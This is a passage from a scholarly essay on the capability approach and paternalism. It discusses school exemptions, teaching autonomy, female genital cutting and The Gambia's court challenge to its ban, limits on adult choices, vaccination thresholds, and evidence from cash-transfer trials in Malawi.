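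The exemption also belongs to the parents. A fourteen-year-old girl who shared their faith and wanted to work at home would have her own reason to leave school. Her cousin might want to go to high school but be afraid to say so. If the parents' wish is enough, both girls leave. An official who spoke to each girl privately could sometimes find out which one wanted to leave, although a girl who depends on her parents may not feel free to answer.

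Parents dispute what schools teach as well as attendance. Dixon and Nussbaum describe *Mozert v. Hawkins County Board of Education*, a 1987 case in which a mother wanted to shield her children from learning about other religions. In the court's view, the state had a compelling reason to see that schools taught pupils about the different groups in their society. But the issue would never have arisen if she had taught her children at home, because American states then hardly regulated what home-schooled children were taught. Requiring that children be educated does little for their later options if nobody checks what they learn.

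### An open future

Critics of exemptions like the one in *Yoder* often appeal to a child's open future, an idea the philosopher Joel Feinberg made well known. The argument is that a child will one day have the right to choose her own way of life, and adults can violate that right in advance by raising her so that most of the choices are gone before she is old enough to make them. Adults therefore have to keep important options open for her, even if neither she nor they want those options now. Schweiger and Graf similarly claim that someone can be wronged by a childhood that reduces the valuable options she has as an adult.

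On this argument, the value of schooling depends on the capability set a girl will have as an adult. The argument strongly supports teaching everyone to read, since reading is useful in almost any life and seldom rules anything out. It offers less support for the later years of school, because time spent there may close off other options.

Suppose Divya, who is equally likely to want a profession or to want to stay near home, has to decide at fifteen whether to stay at school. The nursing college takes only girls who finish school, but tailors will train her at any age. Staying gives her a choice between nursing and tailoring, which Kreps's rule values at 9. Leaving gives her only tailoring, which is worth 6, so she would lose 3 points by leaving.

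But if tailors take only apprentices of fifteen, staying at school leaves her with nursing alone, worth 7, and the advantage of staying falls to 1 point. It may even disappear. Let p be the probability that she will want a profession:

- Staying at school is worth 10p + 4(1 − p) = 4 + 6p.
- Leaving for the apprenticeship is worth 4p + 8(1 − p) = 8 − 4p.

Staying in school is better only if p is greater than 0.4, so a girl who is fairly sure she will want to live near home would do better to leave. Concern for her future might then lead the district to persuade tailors to take older apprentices, which would help her more than an attendance rule.

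No upbringing can leave every option open. A child who grows up speaking one language loses the chance to grow up speaking only another. Some ways of life may survive only if parents raise children in them, so if every Amish child had to spend her adolescence in a large high school, there might eventually be no Amish life for anyone to choose. Supporters of the argument can accept this and ask for enough good options instead of as many as possible. They then need a view about which options matter, as Nussbaum and Begon do.

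They also need evidence, because whether more schooling gives girls more options is partly a question of fact. Schweiger and Graf say that which functionings are fertile is also partly a question of fact. Comparing girls who stayed at school with girls who left would be misleading, since their families probably differed in other ways. A change in the law allows a fairer comparison. If a country extends compulsory schooling for everyone born from a certain January onwards, girls born that month grow up in much the same conditions as girls born the month before, but only the younger girls have to stay at school longer. A sudden difference between the two groups is probably an effect of the law.

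Researchers would have to measure more than years of school. If the younger girls married later, the law might have made them better able to refuse a match, or their parents might simply have waited until school was over. If more of them earned wages, it would matter whether they controlled the money. A woman with more schooling might find it easier to leave a violent husband, but a husband who resented her independence might also become more controlling. A rise in attendance would not reveal which of these things had happened. (Payments that depend on attendance raise the same difficulty.)

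### Whether schools may teach autonomy

A girl can finish school, know her legal rights, and still believe that she should not choose for herself. Nussbaum wants children to learn about different ways of life so that they can really live their own. But she does not want the state to declare that a self-directed life is better than one of religious obedience, because that would disrespect citizens who believe in obedience. She therefore says that teachers in public schools should not tell pupils that argument is a better guide to life than faith.

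Ferracioli and Terlazzo (2014), in *Educating for Autonomy*, think this is too cautious. They start from the philosopher Joseph Raz's account of autonomy, which requires freedom from coercion, a range of options, and the mental capacity to choose among them. They read Nussbaum's "political" autonomy as including only freedom from coercion and the range of options. They want schools to develop the mental capacity too, including a pupil's ability to see herself as entitled to make choices that her community condemns.

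Ferracioli and Terlazzo give the example of Polly, who has had several children and wants no more. Her religious community believes that rape cannot occur within marriage, and she thinks she is not allowed to use contraception. Her husband has sex with her without her consent, and she does not protest. The law would protect her, and her community would not threaten her for using it. Ferracioli and Terlazzo argue that by Nussbaum's political standard, Polly has the capabilities to be safe from assault and to control her fertility, and has chosen not to use them. They themselves think she lacks both, because she doesn't see herself as morally entitled to refuse.

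They are right that Polly's situation differs from that of someone who has considered her options and turned them down. Nussbaum could say that Polly has the outside conditions for refusing but has never developed the internal capability. Anyone concerned with what people can really do has a reason to care about that lack, and school may be the only place where a girl like Polly would hear that she can refuse.

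Ferracioli and Terlazzo argue that public schools should teach children that they are entitled to choose how to live, even if their parents object. They give schools this task because they do not want to make parents teach what they believe is false. They claim that people who have autonomy are less likely to miss out on what they have reason to value, which for some includes a life of obedience. They do not claim that autonomy makes every life better. For example, a gay teenager who learns that he is entitled to live openly may still keep his sexuality private out of respect for his religion.

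This defence is less neutral than it sounds, because telling a pupil that she is morally entitled to reject her family's way of life is making a moral claim that some religions deny. Ferracioli and Terlazzo accept that schools would have to teach respect for choices that certain doctrines condemn. A parent who believes that obedience is a duty will take the teacher to be contradicting that belief, even if the teacher describes autonomy as merely useful.

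A teacher could teach only that rape within marriage is a crime, that contraception is legal, and that nobody may punish a woman for using the law. Few liberals would object, but this would not help Polly much, because the law already protects her and she thinks it would be wrong to use it. If schools stop there, some girls will grow up as she did, but if they go further, they will contradict some parents' religion in front of their children.

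Contradicting Polly's parents seems a smaller wrong than what she endures, at least on questions of violence and consent. It is less clear that schools should be as forthright about whether a daughter ought to live near her parents or marry within her faith. Ferracioli and Terlazzo's proposal also leaves adults free to reject what school taught them. The state would try to ensure that Polly grew up able to say no to her husband, but would leave the decision to her as an adult.

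## Bodily integrity and other limits on adults' choices

Female genital cutting is the removal of some or all of a girl's external genitals for no medical reason. The World Health Organization (WHO) calls it female genital mutilation. Africanews' *'Everything was removed'* (2026) summarises the WHO's classification, which ranges from removing part of the clitoris to narrowing the vaginal opening by cutting and repositioning the labia.

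Nussbaum can condemn female genital cutting without telling anyone how to live. A nun who keeps a vow of celibacy does not use the opportunities for sexual satisfaction that Nussbaum's list protects, but she will still have them if she leaves the convent. A woman who was cut at age four may have lost them permanently. Like a starving man who cannot choose to fast, she has also lost the chance to choose celibacy.

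How much a woman loses depends on the type of cutting, and researchers disagree about the evidence. Earp and Johnsdotter (2020), in *Current critiques of the WHO policy on female genital mutilation*, report that many scholars dispute the usual terminology and factual claims. Capabilities come in degrees, so it is safer to say that cutting reduces a capability, sometimes severely, than that it always destroys one.

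### Why cutting differs from dieting

Some of Nussbaum's students told her that female genital cutting was no worse than American dieting. In response, *Judging Other Cultures* (1999), a chapter of her book *Sex and Social Justice*, lists eight differences between the two practices. Most of these differences concern force, age, permanence, health or subordination.

Adults hold girls down for female genital cutting, whereas dieters give in to social pressure. The girls are often four or five, and nobody asks even older girls for their consent. A father in Ivory Coast said that his twelve-year-old daughter's view was unimportant because he made the decision. The cutting is irreversible, unlike weight loss, and can cause infection, haemorrhage, infertility and obstructed labour. It also helps men control women, as some of its defenders openly say. An Egyptian farmer who objected to his government's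 ban asked whether he was supposed to stand around while his daughter chased men.

The use of force, a child's inability to consent, permanence, a risk to health or a woman's subordination would not justify a ban by itself. Nurses may have to use some force on a child who struggles against an injection, and parents consent to operations for children who are too young to decide. Adults choose permanent sterilisation, climbers risk their health, and a woman may sincerely promise to obey her husband.

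When adults cut a small girl, all five features are present, but age and permanence probably matter most. The adults are making a decision that she could make herself later, and she can never undo it. The operation is not medically necessary, so waiting until she is grown would not endanger her health.

Earp (2022) objects to medically unnecessary genital cutting solely on the basis of consent. He argues that nobody should undergo it without giving informed consent, whatever their sex or their parents' religion, so his principle also forbids circumcising baby boys. Nussbaum relies instead on the size of the loss. She rejects the comparison with boys because people generally believe that male circumcision either does not affect health and sexual functioning or improves them.

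Earp's argument is easier to apply to mild forms of cutting, because it doesn't depend on disputed evidence about how much harm they do. It also implies that circumcising boys is wrong, though many Jewish and Muslim families regard it as a religious duty. Nussbaum's argument avoids that conflict, but she has to say how much tissue or function a girl must lose before cutting becomes unjust. She sets aside symbolic procedures that remove no tissue.

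Women's testimony is of limited help in judging the loss, because a woman cut in infancy has nothing to compare her experience with. Nussbaum describes a rare exception, a Togolese woman named Mariam Razak, who had enjoyed sex before five women held her down and cut her at fifteen. Razak compared the loss to a terminal illness that lasts a lifetime. One woman's account cannot establish what most women lose, but hers cannot be dismissed as a product of adaptation.

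### A woman who consents

In *Tolerating the Intolerable*, Li imagines an adult woman in the United States who has full legal rights and plenty of other options, and who asks for genital cutting without being forced. Having it done in a hospital would also avoid many of the dangers of being cut with a razor blade in a village. Li points out that a 1996 American law forbids clitoridectomy only on minors, which implies that an adult may have one.

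The operation would still be permanent. Gerald Dworkin argued, in discussing paternalism, that some decisions make it difficult or impossible to return to anything like one's starting position, and Hopgood's *Modernity at the cutting edge* applies this point to cutting. Such decisions call for more care, and a simple calculation shows how much more. Suppose the operation is worth 4 to the woman if she never regrets it and −20 if she does, and let q be the probability of regret.

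- If she cannot reverse it, its expected value is 4(1 − q) − 20q = 4 − 24q, which is positive only if q is below one in six.
- If she could reverse it, regret might cost her only 2. The expected value would then be 4(1 − q) − 2q = 4 − 6q, which is positive whenever q is below two in three.

She therefore has a reason to be surer before she makes a permanent choice, and a clinic has a reason to make her wait, but permanence doesn't give an official any special ability to estimate q. The official has a much better case for protecting a four-year-old girl, because nobody can know yet what she will want.

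One could instead deny that the woman's consent is genuine. According to Hopgood, campaigners treat cutting as coercive even when a mother chooses it and her daughter submits more or less willingly. Nussbaum offers evidence from particular places that consent is not free. When she wrote, only about a third of women in Togo could read, and many depended on their husbands for money. The wife of one clan's patriarch said she opposed the practice but would let it happen to her baby daughter, because a woman could not give orders. These facts give good reason to doubt that such women consent freely. But Li's imagined woman can read, earns her own living and knows that other women refuse, so anyone who still denies that she consents is not relying on evidence about her.

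The remaining issue is subordination. The blog Feministe quotes a writer called Mollmann, who argues that cutting would violate human rights even if it were done in the best clinic with an adult's consent. Her reasons are that it exists solely to satisfy stereotypes of what a woman should be, has no health benefits, harms sexual health and has permanent effects. Mollmann recognises that much of this could also apply to breast implants.

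| Feature | Cutting a small girl | Cutting a consenting adult in a clinic | Breast implants for a consenting adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force | Yes | No | No |
| Too young to consent | Yes | No | No |
| Permanence | Yes | Yes | Partly, since a surgeon can remove the implants |
| Harm to health | Often serious | Smaller, but some risks remain | Sometimes chronic pain or difficulty breastfeeding |
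| Subordination | Yes | Possibly | Possibly |

The political philosopher Clare Chambers accepts the comparison and would restrict both. A case study of her work for the REF, Britain's assessment of university research, summarises her view that a society aiming at equality ought to limit even some voluntary choices, including cosmetic surgery. She objects to social norms that make women harm themselves to get something that other people get without harm. If an employer prefers women with large breasts, for example, a woman may need surgery to compete for a job that a man could get without it.

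Chambers is right that a woman's consent doesn't make the norm fair. But the woman is the victim of the norm, and a ban takes away her way of coping with it. If the employer still prefers large breasts, she loses the job because she can't have the operation. A ban might help if it stopped her rivals from having operations too, since nobody would then need one to keep up. The state could also penalise the employer, which would address the unfairness without restricting her.

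Defenders of cutting accuse Western governments of a double standard. They say a woman in Britain can pay a cosmetic surgeon to reduce her labia, while the law may forbid a similar operation for an African woman who wants it for reasons of custom. Earp, in *Between Moral Relativism and Moral Hypocrisy*, takes such charges as a reason to reframe the debate. If two adults consent to the same operation and lose the same thing, a capability theorist has no ground for treating them differently. She can distinguish removing the clitoris from reducing the labia because it probably takes away much more, but that distinction is based on the operation rather than where the patient's family comes from.

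### The challenge to The Gambia's ban

The Gambia made female genital cutting a crime in 2015. According to StopVAW's *The Gambia*, offenders face a fine of up to 50,000 dalasi, about $685, and up to three years in prison. In a 2020 survey that Africanews cites, 73 per cent of women and girls aged 15 to 49 said they had undergone the procedure. Prosecutors have brought fewer than a dozen cases since the ban and won their first convictions in 2023, when a cutter and two mothers pleaded guilty.

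*Navigating the politics of backlash* (Somji, 2025) traces the campaign for repeal to those convictions. Parliament rejected a repeal bill in July 2024. Its sponsor, Almameh Gibba, then went to the Supreme Court with religious leaders, who argue that the ban violates constitutional rights to cultural and religious freedom.

AFP's *Gambia top court hears case to overturn female genital mutilation ban* (2025) reports that hearings began in December 2025. The state opened its defence on 8 July 2026. Its first witness, a National Assembly official, told five judges that the 2015 bill had gone through every required stage, according to allAfrica's *Gambia* (2026). The next day the judges heard government and medical experts and adjourned until 14 July without ruling, according to The Point's *Gender Analysis* (2026). If the judges struck down the ban, The Gambia would be the first country to reverse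 one.

Nussbaum's list also protects religious freedom, so she cannot simply dismiss the plaintiffs' argument. But their argument concerns what adults do to children. Human Rights Watch's *Gambia's Supreme Court to Decide on FGM Ban* (2026) reports that almost two-thirds were cut before the age of five. The principle that lets courts order a blood transfusion for a Jehovah's Witness's child applies here too. Even if the court exempted women who consented as adults, the law would still forbid most of the cutting that takes place.

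Testimony from one of the plaintiffs' own witnesses also made subordination easier to prove. Human Rights Watch reports that the witness, a prominent Muslim leader, said one benefit of the practice was that it reduced women's sexual desire, which "could be a problem for men".

The ban has not been enough to protect girls. In AP's *Meet Gambia's fathers fighting against female genital cutting*, the founder of a network of more than thirty fathers' clubs says that women who wanted to abandon the practice felt they could not decide this in their own families. Adama Baldeh, a member of one club, changed his mind after a doctor told him why his daughter had such painful periods. His wife had suffered the same pain and thought it was normal. The couple needed information more than punishment, although the law may help a mother who has the information and has to argue with her relatives.

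### Nussbaum's other exceptions

In *Creating Capabilities*, Nussbaum (2011) rejects Arneson's view that government should make people take up healthy lifestyles. She still accepts several limits on what adults may do, though her reasons vary.

Health and safety rules are the most ordinary case. Governments set standards for buildings, food and medicines rather than leaving people entirely free to choose dangerous ones. Nussbaum accepts such rules partly because people cannot easily inform themselves. A tenant cannot test the wiring in every flat she visits, so a wiring standard protects her from a danger she did not choose, which is soft paternalism. Nussbaum's other reasons are that many capabilities depend on health and that health has value apart from choice. Those reasons could also support hard paternalism, such as a rule against a danger that the tenant fully understood.

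These reasons are in some tension with her rejection of Arneson's position, because the importance of health might also seem to justify making people exercise. A rough answer is that wiring standards leave a tenant free to live as she likes in a safe flat, while compulsory exercise controls how she lives. This answer works well for wiring and food hygiene, where hardly anyone wants the dangerous option, but less well for an unapproved medicine that a dying patient wants to try.

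Dignity is the only area in which Nussbaum says outright that government should not offer a choice. She imagines a government that gives every citizen a penny, which they can either pay back in exchange for respectful treatment or keep and be humiliated. She finds this unacceptable because her entire list of capabilities starts from the idea of dignity, so a government that humiliated people with their agreement would undermine the reason for giving them capabilities.

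This exception restrains the government much more than the citizen. Suppose a man earns his living at a fair by letting customers insult him. Officials must not insult him, even if he agrees to it, but the exception doesn't entitle them to close his stall. To justify closing it, they would need to argue that he does not really consent, that the act degrades other people like him, or that he must respect himself. The last argument would come close to requiring a functioning, and the penny example doesn't support it.

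Nussbaum says that nearly everyone who uses the capability approach would prohibit slavery, even under a voluntary contract. In this case the government does override a competent adult's choice. By signing, he would give up nearly all his later decisions. If the government refuses to enforce the contract, he loses the price he would have received for himself, but he can still work for the same employer and leave when he likes.

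She is much less definite about selling organs, using hard drugs and playing dangerous sports. These "would appear to destroy some or all capabilities", and she treats the right to do them as a matter of reasonable disagreement. She adds that societies' compromises do not always make sense, since alcohol is very destructive yet legal.

The three activities threaten capabilities in different ways. An addictive drug can weaken the ability to choose, so a person who takes it freely today may be less free to stop next year. A dangerous sport carries only a chance of serious loss, and the player may care about it more than anything else in her life. Selling a kidney takes away no more capability than giving one to a brother, so a country that allows the gift but forbids the sale must have another reason, perhaps a concern that poverty drives people to sell. But a ban leaves the poor seller just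 as poor and with one fewer option, so a government that forbids the sale for his sake ought to offer him a better one.

Suicide is the extreme case of giving up capabilities because it ends all of them at once. Someone in a passing crisis may not be choosing voluntarily, and stopping him is soft paternalism that he may later welcome. A dying patient who has asked for help to die over many months is in a different position. Nussbaum's list of capabilities, as given in the Civil Service College's *Interview with Martha C Nussbaum*, includes being able not to die early, or before life is "so reduced as to be not worth living". Her list therefore does not require the state to protect every additional month of life. It leaves open who decides when a life has reached that point, but her emphasis on choice suggests that the patient's judgement should count for most.

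### Claassen's five categories

An approach with this many exceptions may be less committed to choice than its supporters claim. Claassen's five categories of exception help test this, and some of them include both soft and hard paternalism.

| Category | Reason to promote the functioning | Example | Kind of paternalism |
|---|---|---|---|
| No capacity for choice | The person cannot decide for herself | Feeding an infant | Soft |
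| Training | She needs to practise now to have the capability later | Compulsory schooling | Soft for a young child, hard for a competent adult |
| Support | Other capabilities depend on this functioning | Health and safety rules | Soft if she lacks information, otherwise hard |
| Surrender | She would give up a capability for good | Selling herself into slavery | Hard if her choice is voluntary |
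| Participation | A capability exists only if enough people function | Vaccination | Hard if the aim is to protect her, not paternalist if it is to protect others |

Incapacity covers people who cannot choose, and training mostly covers children. The remaining categories, support, surrender and participation, are not limited to people who are unable to decide. Claassen thinks these categories could extend to almost every capability, so that promoting functionings would no longer be an exception.

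The central capabilities support one another. Good health helps a person work, friendship helps keep her emotionally well, and recreation is good for both health and friendship. If an official may require whatever supports another capability, he can require exercise and even hobbies.

If surrendering a capability includes losing it gradually, many more choices count as surrender. Nussbaum writes that people usually acquire an internal capability by functioning in some way, and may lose it if they have no opportunity to function. A woman who stops speaking her second language will forget it, and one who never sees her friends may have none after ten years. An official could say that either woman is slowly surrendering a capability and make her practise it.

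Participation spreads because people need one another for many of the capabilities on the list. Nobody can play football if everyone else has given it up, and affiliation requires other people. Even the capability to choose a traditional religion depends on there being enough believers to keep it going.

Claassen is right that the categories can spread, but an official who used them this way would skip several steps. To argue from support, he must show that the other capabilities would fail, and a man who never exercises can usually still vote, pray and see his friends for decades. Gradual loss is often reversible, since the woman can take language lessons when she needs them. The ability to plan one's own life is itself a central capability that supports the others. If officials planned everyone's evenings, people would get less practice in planning, so the argument from support also gives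 a reason not to interfere.

These replies limit the exceptions but do not remove them. A theory that let officials require functioning whenever it helped some other capability would no longer protect choice. Adults would still make most decisions for themselves if officials could require functioning only to prevent a large and lasting loss, and only when no less intrusive method would work. Nussbaum's general statements favour this stricter test, but she does not give an exact rule for deciding which cases justify intervention.

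### When one person's options depend on other people

Vaccination is the clearest case of participation, because one can estimate how many people must take part. Suppose that each person with a disease would infect R others if nobody were immune. When a share s of the population is immune, each case infects only R(1 − s) others. The disease dies out if this number is below 1, so that

s > 1 − 1/R

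If R is 15, just over 93 per cent of people must be immune. In a town of 1,000 where the vaccine always works, that means 934 people. If 960 are willing to have it, everyone is protected and the town has no reason of this kind to compel the other 40. If only 850 are willing, the town needs 84 more and could still let 66 refuse.

The argument therefore has a definite limit, unlike a policy that treats vaccination itself as the goal. It also supports trying other methods, such as sending nurses to people's homes, before compulsion. If the town compels someone, its main reason is to protect babies too young for the vaccine and patients for whom it is unsafe. Compulsion for that reason is not paternalism, although it still interferes with the person's liberty and body.

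Voting is a less clear case. The Amish woman can stay at home without taking away anybody's right to vote. But if hardly anyone from a poor district votes, politicians may stop paying attention to it, and the few who do vote will have less influence. Requiring everyone to vote could restore that influence. But nobody knows how many voters would be enough, whereas a disease has a known threshold, and politicians may ignore a district for other reasons.

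Despite her sympathy for the Amish, Nussbaum would consider compulsory voting if it were the only way to make sure that people had the capability to vote. If husbands in a village kept their wives at home on election day, a law that fined every household with a missing voter would let a wife tell her husband that she had no choice, and she would then be able to vote. The requirement would widen her options in practice, as a schooling law can for a girl whose father wants her at home.

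Requiring women to go to the polls would seldom be the only way to protect their ability to vote when their husbands object. The government could first send officials to collect ballots from each house, or punish husbands who prevent their wives from voting. If it does require a woman to go, she should be able to leave her ballot blank, since the aim is to keep her husband from stopping her, not to make her support a candidate.

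The same dependence on others can trap people in a practice they dislike. Suppose every family in a district cuts its daughters, and men there will marry only women who have been cut. A family that stops alone may leave its daughter with no one to marry, so parents who hate the practice might continue it. If half the families stopped together, their sons and daughters could marry one another. A girl's real opportunity to refuse therefore depends on what other families do, and an enforced ban could help parents stop at the same time. This is a further argument for a ban, though a ban on cutting small children is justified without it.

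### Three ways to limit the exceptions

Claassen considers three ways to keep functionings from replacing capabilities as the main aim. A theory can set lower thresholds, protect fewer capabilities, or leave people with more responsibility for the results of their choices.

A lower threshold leaves fewer people below it, so officials have fewer occasions to interfere. If justice requires only that people can expect to reach sixty in reasonable health, the state has less reason to interfere with a man whose diet may kill him at seventy-five. But the threshold also determines what people can claim, so lowering it would weaken the claim of a poor man who wants good medical care and cannot afford it.

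A government could avoid this by using two levels. It might offer everyone care good enough for a normal lifespan, but overrule a competent adult's habits only when they threatened much more immediate and severe harm. This would preserve both the poor man's claim and the freedom of the man with the bad diet. The lower level would still need a defence, particularly in cases such as addiction, where damage builds up over years and may be hard to stop by the time it is severe.

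Shortening the list of central capabilities removes some reasons for interfering. If play were not on the list, officials could not require recreation on the ground that people were losing the ability to play. But they could still require it to support health. Even if the list contained only health and practical reason, officials could justify many requirements this way, because so much else contributes to both. A shorter list would therefore do little to limit such requirements, and people who want to play, or to live with concern for nature, would lose a claim in order to protect others from a requirement that the state need not impose.

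Nussbaum does not say how often society must restore a capability that a person has damaged by his own choices. A man might drink until his liver fails, receive a transplant and start drinking again. If society must keep bringing him back above the threshold, it has a growing financial reason to stop him drinking. If it may decide at some point that he has had his opportunity, it can leave him alone.

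Leaving him alone could mean letting him die, which is a severe harm to accept for the sake of freedom from interference. It would also be unfair if he drank because of an illness he could not control, and Robeyns's doubts about judging responsibility fully apply to him. Society could keep treating him and offer help with his drinking without forcing him to stop. Other people would have to pay for his treatment, and donor livers would still be scarce, so a hospital might reasonably give a liver first to a patient more likely to benefit.

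## What trials show about widening options and requiring outcomes

Surveys mostly record what people do, not what else they could have done, so researchers have to infer whether a policy has widened people's options from their behaviour or ask them.

Some researchers think this is less of a problem for capability theory than it seems. *Inequality, disadvantage and the capability approach* separates what well-being is from how to measure it. A researcher can hold that well-being consists partly of capabilities and still measure functionings, if functionings are what she has good data on. But she then needs to know when functionings are a good guide to capabilities.

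### When behaviour reveals options

Robeyns quotes Rod Hick and Tania Burchardt, who distinguish three situations. In some, a difference in outcomes almost certainly reflects a difference in capability. Their example is assault, since hardly anyone chooses to be attacked. In others, preferences may explain part of the difference, but a government can reasonably act as if they didn't. Undernourishment in a poor district is probably like this, because a few of the hungry may be fasting but most are not. In the rest, a researcher needs more evidence before concluding anything. For example, a sixteen-year-old girl who has left school may have had no way to stay or may have preferred to work.

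How much evidence a government needs depends on what it will do with the conclusion. If it offers food to a fasting man because it wrongly thinks he has none, he can refuse. If it provides a bus because it wrongly thinks a girl left school for lack of one, it wastes the price of the bus. A mistake does more harm when it leads the government to fine people.

It is easier to infer capabilities from functionings when comparing groups. Robeyns has argued that if two groups differ in their functionings, we should presume that they differ in their capabilities, unless someone can give a plausible reason why their members would systematically choose differently. One girl may leave school because she has unusual tastes, but such tastes tend to cancel out among thousands of people. If 70 per cent of the boys in a district attend secondary school and 40 per cent of the girls do, anyone who denies that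 the girls have fewer opportunities has to explain why so many of them would choose not to attend. The Amish have a religious reason not to vote, so we shouldn't presume from their low turnout that they have less opportunity to vote.

Adaptive preferences make the presumption harder to apply. Robeyns describes a patriarchal community where men aggressively teach girls that their place is inside the house. The women could commute to a nearby city, where women from more liberal communities have jobs, but they would need much more courage to do it. Suppose most of them say in a survey that they prefer to stay at home. If a researcher accepts this as a plausible reason, the men's teaching has led her to treat an inequality of opportunity as a difference of taste. If she rejects it because the women were taught to think so, she seems to have to reject the Amish reason too, since the Amish also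 learned their beliefs from their parents.

An experiment can partly resolve this difficulty. Researchers remove an obstacle for a randomly chosen group and compare that group with the rest. If many girls start going to school once the road is safe, their earlier absence was not a settled choice. If they still stay at home, they may not want to go, they may have given up on it, or something else may be stopping them. Researchers therefore learn more from a change in behaviour than from no change. They learn much less from a change when they have paid for attendance itself, because a girl who attends for the money may already have been able to attend.

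### Cash with and without a condition in Malawi

A conditional cash transfer pays poor families only if they do something specified, such as sending a child to school, while an unconditional transfer has no such requirement. In *Cash or Condition?*, Baird, McIntosh and Özler (2011) compared the two in Zomba, a poor district of southern Malawi. They believed theirs was the first experiment to compare conditional cash, unconditional cash and no cash by random assignment.

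The researchers studied 2,284 girls and young women aged 13 to 22 who had never married and were in school when the trial began. They randomly assigned whole areas, 161 in all. They offered conditional cash to 506 girls in 46 areas, unconditional cash to 283 girls in 27 areas, and nothing to the other 1,495. Throughout 2008 and 2009, parents received $4 to $10 a month and girls $1 to $5, which together came to nearly a tenth of an average household's spending. A girl in the conditional group who missed more than a fifth of school days in one month lost the next month's payment, but could earn later ones by returning.

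A girl can choose not to attend school under either programme. In Sen's notation, unconditional cash gives her the set {school with cash, no school with cash}, while conditional cash gives her {school with cash, no school without cash}. The condition aims at a functioning, school attendance, by withholding the cash from girls who don't attend, which is milder than a compulsory schooling law.

A simple model shows which girls the condition affects. Let m be how much a girl values the cash, and let s be how much more she values attending school than leaving, so s is negative if she would rather leave.

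- With unconditional cash, she attends if s > 0.
- With conditional cash, she attends if s + m > 0.

The condition changes the behaviour only of girls for whom s lies between −m and 0. Suppose the cash is worth 5. A girl for whom school is worth −3 would leave and gain 5 from unconditional cash, whereas with the condition she attends and gains only 2. A girl for whom school is worth −8 leaves either way, and gains 5 from one programme and nothing from the other. Judged by what the girls themselves want, the condition never makes anyone better off than the same amount of unconditional cash would. (Cash can also raise s, for example by letting a family manage without a daughter's wages, so unconditional cash may increase attendance too.)

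Anyone who defends the condition must therefore argue that the girl is mistaken about school, that her parents are deciding against her interests, that her schooling benefits other people, or that the money saved would do more good elsewhere. Baird and colleagues ask policymakers to say which problem they want to correct and, if possible, to show that it exists. They found no evidence in Zomba of a conflict between girls and their parents over schooling.

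The results at the end of the two years depended on the outcome:

| Outcome | No cash | Change with conditional cash | Change with unconditional cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terms enrolled, out of six | 4.79 | +0.54 | +0.23 |
| School days attended in 2009, among enrolled girls | 81% | +8.0 points | +5.8 points* |
| English reading test, in standard deviations | 0 | +0.14 | −0.03* |
| Ever married | 18.0% | −1.2 points* | −7.9 points |
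| Ever pregnant | 24.7% | +2.9 points* | −6.7 points |

*Not statistically significant, even at the 10 per cent level.*

Conditional cash did more for schooling than unconditional cash, which raised enrolment by only 43 per cent as much and brought no detectable improvement in test scores. The evidence for a difference between the two programmes is good for enrolment and weaker for English scores. The difference in attendance over the whole of 2009 could easily be due to chance, partly because the researchers found legible registers for fewer than half the girls they looked for.

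The enrolment figures come from teachers. The girls' own reports reversed the ranking, with unconditional cash adding 0.41 terms and conditional cash 0.23. When the researchers checked one term against school registers, they found that 17 per cent of the girls without cash who said they were enrolled had never attended. Girls with unconditional cash exaggerated about as often, but girls with conditional cash, whose attendance the programme already monitored, did so less than half as often. So even a functioning as visible as going to school can be hard to measure. The researchers decided against surprise classroom visits because girls with unconditional cash might have concluded that they had to attend.

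Unconditional cash reduced marriage and pregnancy far more than conditional cash did, and the researchers explain why by dividing the girls into three groups. About 61 per cent would be in school early in 2010 with or without a condition, 8 per cent only with the condition, and 31 per cent in neither case. Almost no girl still in school had married. Among those who had left, about half had married in the areas with conditional cash or no cash, compared with a quarter in the areas with unconditional cash. Conditional payments stopped when a girl left school, so the girls most likely to marry early lost the money.

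This is some of the trial's best evidence about options. Nobody paid these girls to stay single, and the researchers found no sign that the girls thought they had to stay single. If girls put off marriage when their families have a little more money, at least some early marriages are due to poverty rather than a settled wish to marry young. About a quarter of the girls who were sexually active at the start said they had begun the relationship because they needed the man's help or wanted gifts or money.

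It is less clear whose options the cash widened. In the unconditional areas, each extra dollar a month offered to parents lowered a girl's chance of marrying by 1.7 percentage points, which suggests that some parents married off their daughters for economic reasons. The estimated effect of offering the extra dollar to the girl herself was about as large, but too uncertain to rely on. If the money means a father can afford to keep his daughter at home, he gains an option, but she gains one only if he lets her decide whether to marry.

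The results also differed by age. Among girls aged sixteen and over, conditional cash had no advantage in English, and unconditional cash had a larger advantage in preventing marriage and pregnancy than it did among younger girls. This fits the view that the case for requiring functionings weakens during adolescence, although the reason here is the girls' outcomes rather than their right to decide.

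### After the payments ended

The researchers returned in 2012, more than two years after the last payment, and interviewed close to 90 per cent of the original sample. Baird, McIntosh and Özler (2019), in *When the Money Runs Out*, report that the effects of unconditional cash on marriage and pregnancy had disappeared. Marriages and births rose sharply after the final payments among the girls who had received the cash. They were soon as likely as the other girls to have married or had a child, though those who had married had done so about half a year later on average.

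If poverty was pushing girls into marriage, it is unsurprising that they married once the unconditional cash stopped, though a critic could conclude that the cash had achieved nothing lasting. It gave them an option for two years, and an option with a known end date is not robust in Robeyns's sense.

The follow-up also measured empowerment, which is closer to capability than enrolment is, using an index of questions about self-esteem, social participation, aspirations and what the women wanted for their children's education. Women who had received unconditional cash scored 0.16 standard deviations lower than women who had received nothing, and the gap was wider among those who had married. None of the differences among these women remained significant once the researchers corrected for testing fourteen main outcomes. If the lower score does reflect a real effect, it would be troubling for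 a programme meant to widen options.

Conditional cash showed little lasting effect among the same group. Its gains in schooling were no longer detectable in 2012, though the researchers could not rule out a positive effect. Most of these girls would have finished primary school anyway, since 88 per cent of those who received no cash did.

The effects lasted among girls who had already left school when the trial began. The researchers analysed them separately and offered them only conditional cash. By 2012, these young women had completed about 0.6 more years of school than similar women who received no cash, were 10.7 percentage points less likely to have married, and had 0.15 fewer children on average. They also wanted smaller families. No comparable group received unconditional cash, so nobody can tell how much of this came from the condition and how much from the money.

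Their extra schooling did not bring higher earnings, better health or a higher empowerment score. In 2008, only 6 per cent of adults in Zomba had a formal income. In Nussbaum's terms, the programme may have developed an internal capability that the local economy gave the women little chance to use. In Wolff and de-Shalit's terms, schooling there seems to have been fertile for delaying marriage but not for earning a living.

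Unconditional cash may have had one lasting benefit, which went to children born to recipients during the programme, who had made no choice themselves. They were taller for their age than children born to women who received no cash. Baird and colleagues treat this finding as exploratory because the cash also affected which women had children and when.

### A label instead of a condition in Morocco

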